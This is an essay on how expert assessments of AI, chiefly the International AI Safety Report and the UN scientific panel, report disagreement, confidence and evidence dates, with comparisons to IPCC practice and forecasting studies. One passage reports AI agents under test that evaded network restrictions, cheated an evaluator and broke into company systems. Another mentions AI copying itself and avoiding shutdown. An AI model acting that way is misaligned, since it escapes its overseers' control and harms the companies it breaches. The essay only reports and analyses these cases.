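# How expert assessments of fast-moving AI should report dissent, uncertainty and expiry dates

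## What these reports are and what their readers need to know

An expert assessment is a report in which a group of specialists judges the evidence on a question for people who have to make decisions about it. Such reports have been written on climate change and biodiversity for decades. Governments began to commission them on artificial intelligence in 2023. Much of the evidence on AI is new and disputed, and some of it goes out of date within months.

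A single study presents new data from one experiment or data set. Experts writing an assessment mostly collect no new data; they read existing studies and judge what the findings mean together. The *Preliminary Report* written for the United Nations by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compares two findings about jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms. In Denmark, the effect on employment, hours and wages was close to zero. The panel takes the gap as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the gap could also come from a difference in how the two research teams measured exposure to AI. An assessment adds judgement about which explanation is more likely, and the experts writing it can disagree about that.

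An assessment also differs from a forecast. Most of its findings concern what researchers have already observed, so a reader has to judge them by the evidence, whereas a forecast can later be checked against what happened. An assessment may still contain forecasts. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a section on what AI might be able to do by 2030. It draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and on four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stagnation to faster progress.

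Policy advice goes further and tells a government what to do. Neither of the large AI series sets out to do this. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Avoiding recommendations is hard in practice. The panel writes that developers, governments and scientists need more sustained talks with one another, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. This comes close to a recommendation because the UN created the panel.

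### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. The second full edition, with more than 100, came out on 3 February 2026 (press release from the chair's office, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). All three appeared shortly before international AI summits, held in Seoul, Paris and India respectively, and two shorter updates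 came out between the full editions.

The subject is general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A writing team of more than 30 people has full discretion over the content, and the chair is ultimately responsible for it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products are among those assessed. The writers incorporate comments where they think it appropriate.

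Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. The panel has one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States had a nominee on the 2025 panel but is not on the 2026 list. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

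The 2025 report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment that the 2026 report leaves out. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work. A reader comparing the two editions could mistake this narrower scope for a sign that the omitted problems have gone away.

### The UN panel

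The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release for the first of a series of shorter thematic briefs, gives the resolution's date as 26 August 2025. The Assembly appointed 40 experts from all five UN regional groups for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

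The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is broader than the Safety Report's because it covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, including in health, farming, education and human rights, though it is narrower in excluding military uses. The panel must produce an annual summary report and present it at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements.

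The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its *Preliminary Report* quickly. Its members took up their appointments in February 2026 and first met in March. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online before publishing the report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. In the launch press release, the panel promised a first comprehensive report for 2027. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

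Both series have to satisfy governments while staying independent of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He adds that institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. Writers under that pressure may be tempted to play down disagreements to avoid giving offense.

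The two series also share people. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The same finding in both is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups call their readers' position an "evidence dilemma". In the 2025 edition, Bengio explains that because AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, policymakers must weigh the benefits and risks of coming systems before much evidence exists. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it may be too late to reduce the risk. The 2026 edition describes the risks of acting early more strongly, warning that early measures can become entrenched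 and that some may do harm.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives more prominence to the risk of delay than to the risk of acting too early. In its executive summary, the Panel warns that evidence lags behind AI development and may arrive after the moment for a decision has passed. The risk of deciding now on insufficient scientific grounding appears only in the governance chapter. Someone who reads only the summary will therefore see a stronger case for acting than someone who reads the whole report.

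A better assessment cannot remove the dilemma, because assessments are late too. Researchers have to run and publish their studies before assessment writers can read them, draft a report and send it out for review. Bengio points to arrangements that may ease the dilemma, including risk management frameworks in which new evidence of a risk triggers measures fixed in advance. Such a framework depends on somebody noticing that the evidence has changed, which is difficult if the original finding came without a date or any sign of how firm it was.

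Few readers can fill in what is missing from a report. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack people with the skills to test the leading models themselves. A ministry in that position has to rely almost entirely on the report's text.

### Benchmarks and task horizons

Many findings about what AI can do rest on one of two measures. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems are scored. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has 2,500 questions that its makers designed to be hard for general-purpose models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

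A high test score can mean less than it seems to. The panel warns that models may have memorised answers that were online during training, and that once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the scores no longer show which model is more capable. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in tests before release but worse on messier real work.

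The second measure, the task horizon, is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight, can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A percentage would be more useful than the word "reliably" in their summary, because the same system has a longer horizon at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

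Horizons grow quickly. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If a horizon of *h* minutes doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A half-hour horizon would grow in a year to about an hour and forty minutes at the slower rate and four hours at the faster one. This is an extrapolation, and the trend could speed up or slow down. But even at the slower rate, the half-hour figure would be too low by a factor of three before the next annual edition.

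### Three questions for any finding

A reader who wants to act on a finding needs to know who disagrees with it, how sure the authors are, and whether it is still true. A report can answer two of these well and fail on the remaining one. Take an invented sentence:

> AI agents can carry out routine software repairs without supervision.

Suppose thirty authors back that sentence with recent results from several good studies. Twenty-two of them think the results hold for ordinary organisations. The other eight have spent years working on old, badly documented programs and think the results do not carry over to them, because the test programs were tidy. The report prints the sentence unchanged, and a minister takes it for the view of all thirty. If that minister's tax system runs on forty-year-old code, the eight authors' reasoning was the most useful information the group could have given.

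Real reports do better than this, though unevenly. Bengio and colleagues give both positions on jobs: some economists expect new work to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Elsewhere they include a table of things that "most experts agree" AI cannot do, such as independently carrying out projects that take several days. The word "most" implies that some experts disagree, but the table doesn't give their number or their reasons.

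Now suppose that all thirty authors agree and the results are a month old, but all the evidence comes from one company's test of its own product on fifty repairs. The wording would be the same if twenty independent studies supported it, and it gives neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence. Likelihood is how probable the authors think a statement or an event is. Confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is, and how far experts agree on it. We can have high confidence in a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, while a 50% chance that AI will halve the number of programming jobs by 2030 might be little more than a guess. Confidence can also differ within one topic. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content for scams and blackmail as well documented, but the data on how common or severe it is as limited. A government can therefore be confident that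 the harm is real, but should distrust any precise figure for its extent.

Last, suppose that the authors agreed and the evidence was strong, but they stopped reading in December. That date is the evidence cut-off, after which no new evidence is considered for the report. The 2026 Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, about two months before it appeared. A gap of that size can matter. Writing on the previous edition ended on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front, admitting that he had until recently thought one of these tests out of reach and asking readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were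 written.

The minister with the invented sentence has no such note. The report comes out in February and the minister opens it in October, when agents can also manage large repairs that they couldn't in December. The ministry hires engineers for work that no longer needs them. If the report had given the December date beside the sentence, the minister would have known to check whether it was still true before hiring. The date would not have helped with the eight dissenters in the first case or the fifty repairs in the second.

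## Deciding what agreement means and who answers for the text

A group's rules determine whether authors who doubt a sentence, like the eight who doubted the one about software repairs, can stop it, reword it or print their reasons beside it. The group should settle these rules before it starts drafting, because once a sentence is in dispute, people will judge any proposed rule by what it would do to that sentence.

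"Consensus" can mean unanimity, where every member supports the text; the absence of sustained objection, where members with mild doubts let a sentence pass; or broad support, where some members remain opposed. Any one of the thirty authors could have stopped the sentence if unanimity were required, but the support of twenty-two would probably have been enough to print it under a broad-support rule.

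### A chair with the last word

The chair of the International AI Safety Report decides its scope, the membership of its writing group and its content, down to the final wording. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of principles and procedures, sets out these rules. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus, but if they fail, the chair decides.

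These rules formally covered only the 2024 interim report and the full report that followed it, and the government meant to revise them before any further edition. In July 2025, with the 2026 edition in preparation, the government's web page for Bengio's report still offered the 2024 version. Bengio and colleagues describe the arrangement a little differently in the 2026 edition, where the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the chair's leadership. If most of the writers wanted a sentence and the chair did not, the chair would prevail under the 2024 rules, but under the newer wording it is unclear who would.

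Being named as a contributor commits a person to very little. Under the 2024 rules, the writers and senior advisers "assume shared credit" for the report, but in the 2025 edition's disclaimer Bengio states that it "does not represent the views of the Chair" or of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups. Taken literally, this means that even the person who had the final say over the wording did not hold the views in it. The 2026 disclaimer's wording, "does not necessarily represent", is more believable, but readers still can't tell which contributors agree with which findings.

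A reader learns even less from an outside reviewer's name. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so a reviewer whose main objection they rejected appears in the same list as one whose suggestions they all accepted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

The main advantage of leaving decisions to a chair is speed. The interim report took about six months. A chair can also keep a sentence clear when thirty people each want to qualify it. But a chair can be wrong, and then it matters whether people who disagree have somewhere to say so.

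Under the 2024 rules, members of the advisory panel see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the interim report, Bengio included a page headed "Differing views" with two entries, both from the Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe. In one, he objected that the tone was excessively negative and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the other, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

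These named dissents concern tone and coverage, and neither disputes a particular finding. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no "Differing views" page, although the rules also allow dissent in footnotes. Seoighe was still on the panel in 2025. He may have been satisfied by then, or may have decided that another note wasn't worth the trouble. One added line would settle the question, such as a statement that all 33 nominees could have added a note and none did.

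The larger gap is that the rules let only government nominees print a disagreement, even though the writers know the evidence best.

### Broad consensus

The forty members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI share responsibility for its first report. In the disclaimer, the panel claims "a broad consensus among its members" but says no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

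Having their name on this report therefore commits members to more than having it on the Safety Report does. Each member agrees with most of what is in it, but that doesn't show how many members support any one sentence. Suppose the report has 100 findings and each of the forty members rejects five of them, which makes 200 objections. If the objections are spread evenly, two members oppose each finding. If they all fall evenly on the same ten findings, twenty members, or half the panel, oppose each of those. The disclaimer would be true in both cases, and the ten contested findings are likely to be the ones that governments care about most.

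It is also unclear who can block a sentence. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. That job falls to its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel covers members' conflicts of interest but gives no rule for settling disagreements among members. A week after the first report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked the panel to publish such a rule, including the threshold for consensus and the treatment of minority positions, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They think the first report smooths over disagreements that the panel has a mandate to document.

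A panel of forty could answer most of this criticism by asking its members about each main finding separately and printing the result:

> Of 40 members, 27 agree with this finding, 5 disagree and 8 have no view because it lies outside their field.

The eight matter as much as the five. Experts on child safety may have no opinion about computer chip supply, but under broad consensus their silence looks like support.

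A vote would give a clearer threshold. In May 2025, before the General Assembly created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that would approve each report. The council would aim for consensus and fall back on a two-thirds majority, with provision for notes of dissenting opinions. Any change to the wording would also need two-thirds, so in a council of 30, eleven members could defeat an amendment. The experts' draft would therefore usually survive, whereas a unanimity rule favours members who want a sentence removed.

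When a panel votes, readers can mistake the count for evidence. If the only people who have studied the question are the ten on the losing side of a 20 to 10 vote, that result should worry a reader more than a 16 to 14 vote among equally informed members.

### Approval by governments, line by line

The IPCC gives governments the final say over only part of the text. Scientists write long chapters, which the member governments accept as a whole without discussing each sentence. The Summary for Policymakers has a separate procedure, called approval, in which government delegates meet with the scientists who drafted it and go through it line by line, moving on when those present agree.

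A single delegation can hold up a sentence until the others change it or drop it. The scientists have some protection because the summary has to stay consistent with the chapters, so governments can remove a true statement more easily than they can insert a false one. In Berlin in 2014, for example, delegates cut figures showing emissions by countries' income group from the summary on reducing emissions. The material stayed in the underlying report, where fewer officials would see it.

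In return, governments commit themselves to the text, so a minister whose delegation approved a sentence can't easily call it alarmist a year later. The named lead authors answer for their chapters. Being listed as a reviewer doesn't imply agreement here either, since the IPCC promises to acknowledge all its expert reviewers, whatever they thought of the report.

The IPCC's principles also require it to explain differing views, and record them on request, when governments cannot reach consensus on a report. Disagreements about science go into the scientific document, and those about policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. Lead authors must also identify competing views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. These rules are better than those either AI series has published because they put the reasons for disagreement in the text and separate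 scientists' doubts about the data from governments' dislike of the conclusion.

The procedure is slow. IPCC assessment cycles take six to seven years, according to Oweke, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022) describes a two-week online session that ended about 40 hours late. AI reports could not work at that pace. Even if task horizons doubled only every seven months, six years would bring about ten doublings, a thousandfold increase. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but even a small fraction of that growth would make a six-year-old report useless.

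Governments also had political reasons for not copying the IPCC. Oweke reports that during the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says its findings need no UN review or approval. This keeps diplomats from changing the text, but it also means no government has committed itself to the findings. The IPCC's rule on differing views does not depend on line-by-line approval, and an AI panel could adopt it without delay.

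### What the consensus on sea level left out

A different problem arises among scientists themselves, and keeping governments out would not solve it. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala described it in *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science*. Their main example was the IPCC's forecast of sea-level rise from earlier that year.

Ice sheets raise sea level when their surface melts and when their glaciers slide into the ocean. Models could handle surface melting fairly well by then, but they could not reproduce the acceleration that researchers had recently seen in some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica. The IPCC had no agreed way to estimate how much further this acceleration would go, so it left any further acceleration out of its projected range, a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century. The previous assessment, in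 2001, had given 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. A reader comparing the two ranges would have thought the worst case had become milder, even though scientists had found a new reason to worry.

The IPCC did disclose the omission in its summary. It estimated roughly 10 to 20 centimetres more if the faster ice flow grew in step with temperature, and warned that larger values were possible. But someone copying the range into a planning document could easily leave those caveats out. The IPCC never meant 59 centimetres as an upper limit, but an engineer who saw only the range might have designed a sea wall for it.

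Oppenheimer and his co-authors argued that seeking consensus tends to exclude what experts understand least, because they can't agree on it. They thought this had been acceptable early in the IPCC's life, when a united statement of the basics mattered more. By 2007 the basics were established, and governments also needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities. They wanted assessments to make more use of expert judgement where models fell short, and to describe the range of views members had expressed. The IPCC's next full assessment, in 2013, included an estimate for faster ice flow, and the top of its likely range for sea-level rise went up to 82 centimetres. Only part of that increase came from the ice, because the scenarios and reference years had also changed.

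The equivalent in AI is the chance that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. It could matter more than anything else in a forecast, and nobody has a well-tested model of it. Bengio and colleagues avoid the IPCC's mistake by including it. They consider it plausible that progress until 2030 could slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up its own development. But this range excludes almost nothing. A group in that position could give one estimate without the disputed effect and another with it, and state how many authors support each.

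### "Some experts" and "others"

Authors who can't agree often write something like "some experts think this, while others think that", which is quick to write and offends nobody. One test of how much such sentences tell a reader is whether they give names, numbers or reasons. The table shows the results for a small sample of six passages from the two AI series: the "About this report" pages of all three editions of the Safety Report, the highlights and the conclusion of the 2024 interim report, and the executive summary of the UN panel's first report. It counts every statement that experts disagree, whatever its wording.

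| Passage | Statements that experts disagree | "Some experts … other experts" | With names | With numbers | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2024, "About this report" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety Report 2024, highlights | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety Report 2024, conclusion | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety Report 2025, "About this report" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety Report 2026, "About this Report" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
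| UN panel 2026, executive summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six statements are too few for percentages, and they are short passages with less room for reasons than a chapter has. Still, none of the six gives a name or a number. Three make the same general admission, that the contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", without identifying the questions. The 2026 edition drops this admission from its opening page.

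The only statement that gives reasons is also the most useful. In the interim report, Bengio traces disagreement about large-scale risks to different expectations about what society will do to limit them, how well that will work and how fast AI will advance. A minister can act on this, because if the dispute is partly about whether safeguards will work, testing them is a way to narrow it.

The only "some experts" sentence in the sample concerns the speed of progress. Some experts consider a slowdown "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". One person could hold both positions, since very rapid progress can be possible even if a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome. The experts may have been far apart, or many of them might have accepted both halves of the sentence.

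The 2026 edition's sentence on economists' views about jobs has the same form and also gives no numbers. The 2024 rules require reports to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community", but sentences of this form usually don't explain why experts disagree.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used it on a much larger question in September 2026, in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is about a security breach that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel writes that some experts think such behaviour could plausibly lead to human marginalisation or extinction, that others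 dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of their likelihood exists.

A reader can't tell from this whether the sceptics are a handful or a majority, or whether any of them sit on the panel. The sentence would describe a dispute in the field if all forty members thought extinction plausible and the "others" were outsiders, but if the panel itself were split, readers wouldn't learn that its own members disagreed.

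In the best-known reply, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) describe the panel's stance as a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern about the models. They attribute the breach to a company's familiar failure of secure design and oversight. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They argue that holding companies liable for such failures would be reason enough to act, without relying on a contested story about catastrophe.

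They are right that two balanced clauses can make a question look more evenly divided than it is. But the distortion can favour either side. If most experts took extinction seriously, the same sentence would overstate support for the sceptics. Their point about liability is stronger, because it shows that a government may not need to settle the dispute. The panel does discuss liability in the brief, but says it is hard to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. The brief would have served readers better with a sentence explaining which disagreements about the evidence separate the two camps, and which decisions depend on them.

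### Disagreement by staying out

People can also disagree with a report by refusing to take part, which is harder to see than a printed dissent. The United States, which had nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for the two earlier editions, declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues leave the United States off the list of nominating countries without noting its absence.

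The US government did not support the report, but researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write it, and the leading American AI companies reviewed it. The government's refusal therefore does not show that American scientists reject the findings. It still matters more than most countries' would, because the US has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel, and so its government is the one best placed to act on the report.

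Readers can't tell from a missing name whether the objection was to a finding, to the whole exercise or to international bodies in general. Only an objection to a finding would give them reason to look at the evidence again. A short note saying who was invited, who declined and any reason they gave would fix this. The same applies to individuals who leave. The Safety Report's contributor lists already have a format for this, recording that Pascale Fung advised on the report before joining Meta and Paul Christiano before joining the US AI Safety Institute. A resignation over the content could be recorded in the same place.

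### Who sits on the panel and who pays for it

Any rule for reaching agreement applies only to the people chosen to take part. If many of them share an interest, they can reach an honest consensus that a differently chosen group would not have. The UN panel has faced this criticism since its first report.

The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation built on technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel gives no amounts or conditions for these donations and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They argue that the panel asks for the public's trust without giving it the means to check, though they stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also declare connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the outlet that published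 the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

Oweke notes that four of the panel's forty members hold their main job at big American technology companies. In September, the British newspaper Byline Times published a sharper accusation. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products it assesses.

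The UN says members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Disclosing an interest to the UN does not by itself make it public, and the UN does not describe what happens after a member discloses one. The UN also says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, which answers the fear that officials might rewrite findings. But the secretariat's role is wider than governments had intended. According to Oweke, they wanted the UN to give only administrative and logistical help, and did not want to place the secretariat in its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat and may provide "other substantive support as requested by the Panel".

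Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable public database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. They want the UN panel to publish its declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal. Recusal would most help a reader of a particular finding. If a member who works for a company stepped aside when the panel assessed that company's product, and the report recorded this, the reader would no longer have to guess whether the employer had influenced the finding.

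Excluding industry's input or evidence altogether has drawbacks. Bengio took no input from companies for the interim Safety Report, to avoid conflicts of interest, but invited it for the next edition because companies drive most of the progress and do much of the safety research. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for warning against developers' assessments of their own systems while relying on developers' benchmark scores. The interim report's reference list puts an asterisk beside every source that an AI company published, and beside preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. Moving that asterisk from the reference list to the finding would let a minister see at once when a claim about a product comes mainly from the company that sells it.

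## Finding out where experts disagree, and why, before drafting

Authors can explain a disagreement only if somebody has found it first. Many writing groups don't look for disagreements until reviewers comment on a draft, but by then the draft has influenced everyone who read it. An expert who would have put the chance of some event at 60% reads "unlikely" and has to decide whether the point is worth arguing about with colleagues. Many will just suggest a softer word. Meetings can have the same effect when a senior member speaks first.

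People's answers become more alike even when nobody argues with them. In a 2011 experiment at ETH Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people the same factual questions five times. Those who saw other people's answers between rounds moved closer to one another, but the group's collective estimate got no more accurate. Someone who saw only the final answers could have mistaken their narrow range for a sign that the group knew the answer.

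Elicitation avoids this problem by collecting experts' separate judgements in a structured way, usually as probabilities. It works best before anyone drafts text for the group to sign.

### One question, asked twice

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer in writing, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary, and they answer again, sometimes over several rounds. In the more recent IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them with one another, and then make a second private estimate. This suits a writing group, whose members talk to one another anyway.

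The facilitator first settles the exact question, because two people can both answer yes to "Will AI progress accelerate dramatically?" and mean different things. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, wanted to know whether AI might soon speed up its own development. According to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), they asked for the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

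Effective compute combines growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms into one quantity. It is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match a newer model using the older algorithms. If they double the computing power and find algorithms that need half as much of it, effective compute grows fourfold. The question has a quantity, a threshold and a deadline, and the organisers specified an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models perform equally well. METR still found signs in the written answers that participants had read the terms differently.

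The answer format also affects people's estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds. Experts are probably less sensitive to this, but a facilitator should still ask everyone to answer in the same format.

Each expert then answers alone. Under the IDEA protocol, they give the lowest probability they find plausible, then the highest, then their best estimate, and briefly explain their reasons.

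Next, the facilitator circulates the estimates and reasons without names, and the group discusses them without needing to reach agreement. The discussion is meant to show whether the experts understood the question the same way and knew about the same studies, so it helps to start with the reasons for the highest and lowest estimates.

The experts then make a second estimate, again in private. Privacy lets them change their estimates without embarrassment if an argument convinced them, or keep them without delaying the meeting if none did.

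Finally, the group publishes every estimate, or at least the range and quartiles, along with the number of people who answered and the main reasons for the lowest and highest estimates. Publishing both rounds also lets readers see how much the discussion changed the estimates.

The group must report its results in terms that match the question it asked. The institute got this wrong in 2025 in a survey of AI experts. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain of moderate progress, and expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the error, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the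 LEAP survey* recounts.

A writing group could reasonably do all this for the ten or so findings that decisions are most likely to depend on, but it can't do it for every sentence.

### How far argument moves people

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what happens when experts have much more time to persuade one another than a writing group could spare. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions.

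Specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among the relevant specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

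Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence for what they already thought because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Members of a writing group could easily make the same mistake about one another, and would find out only by comparing private answers.

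Some participants have offered more mundane explanations. They said they were tired by the time the two camps met, and that comment threads were a poor place to untangle complicated arguments. The institute's next project addressed at least the second complaint by adding video calls to the written discussion. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

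In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their change of mind to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

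Scholars in other fields who have worked with their opponents describe something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which may be more useful to a reader than knowing that someone changed their mind.

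The institute also asked its 22 participants to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But judging by the participants' own numbers, answering one of their top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

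The two groups disagreed more about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

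When the Forecasting Research Institute widened the question to several severe outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. An author who wrote that these experts disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming would have misreported their disagreement.

Events may narrow disagreement more than argument does. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters,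 which halved the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. Individually, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. The survey can't show what caused the change, and this question is easier to agree on than the risk of extinction.

Superforecasters sometimes rate AI risks as more likely than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts from the panel's ninth wave, which ended in June. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%.

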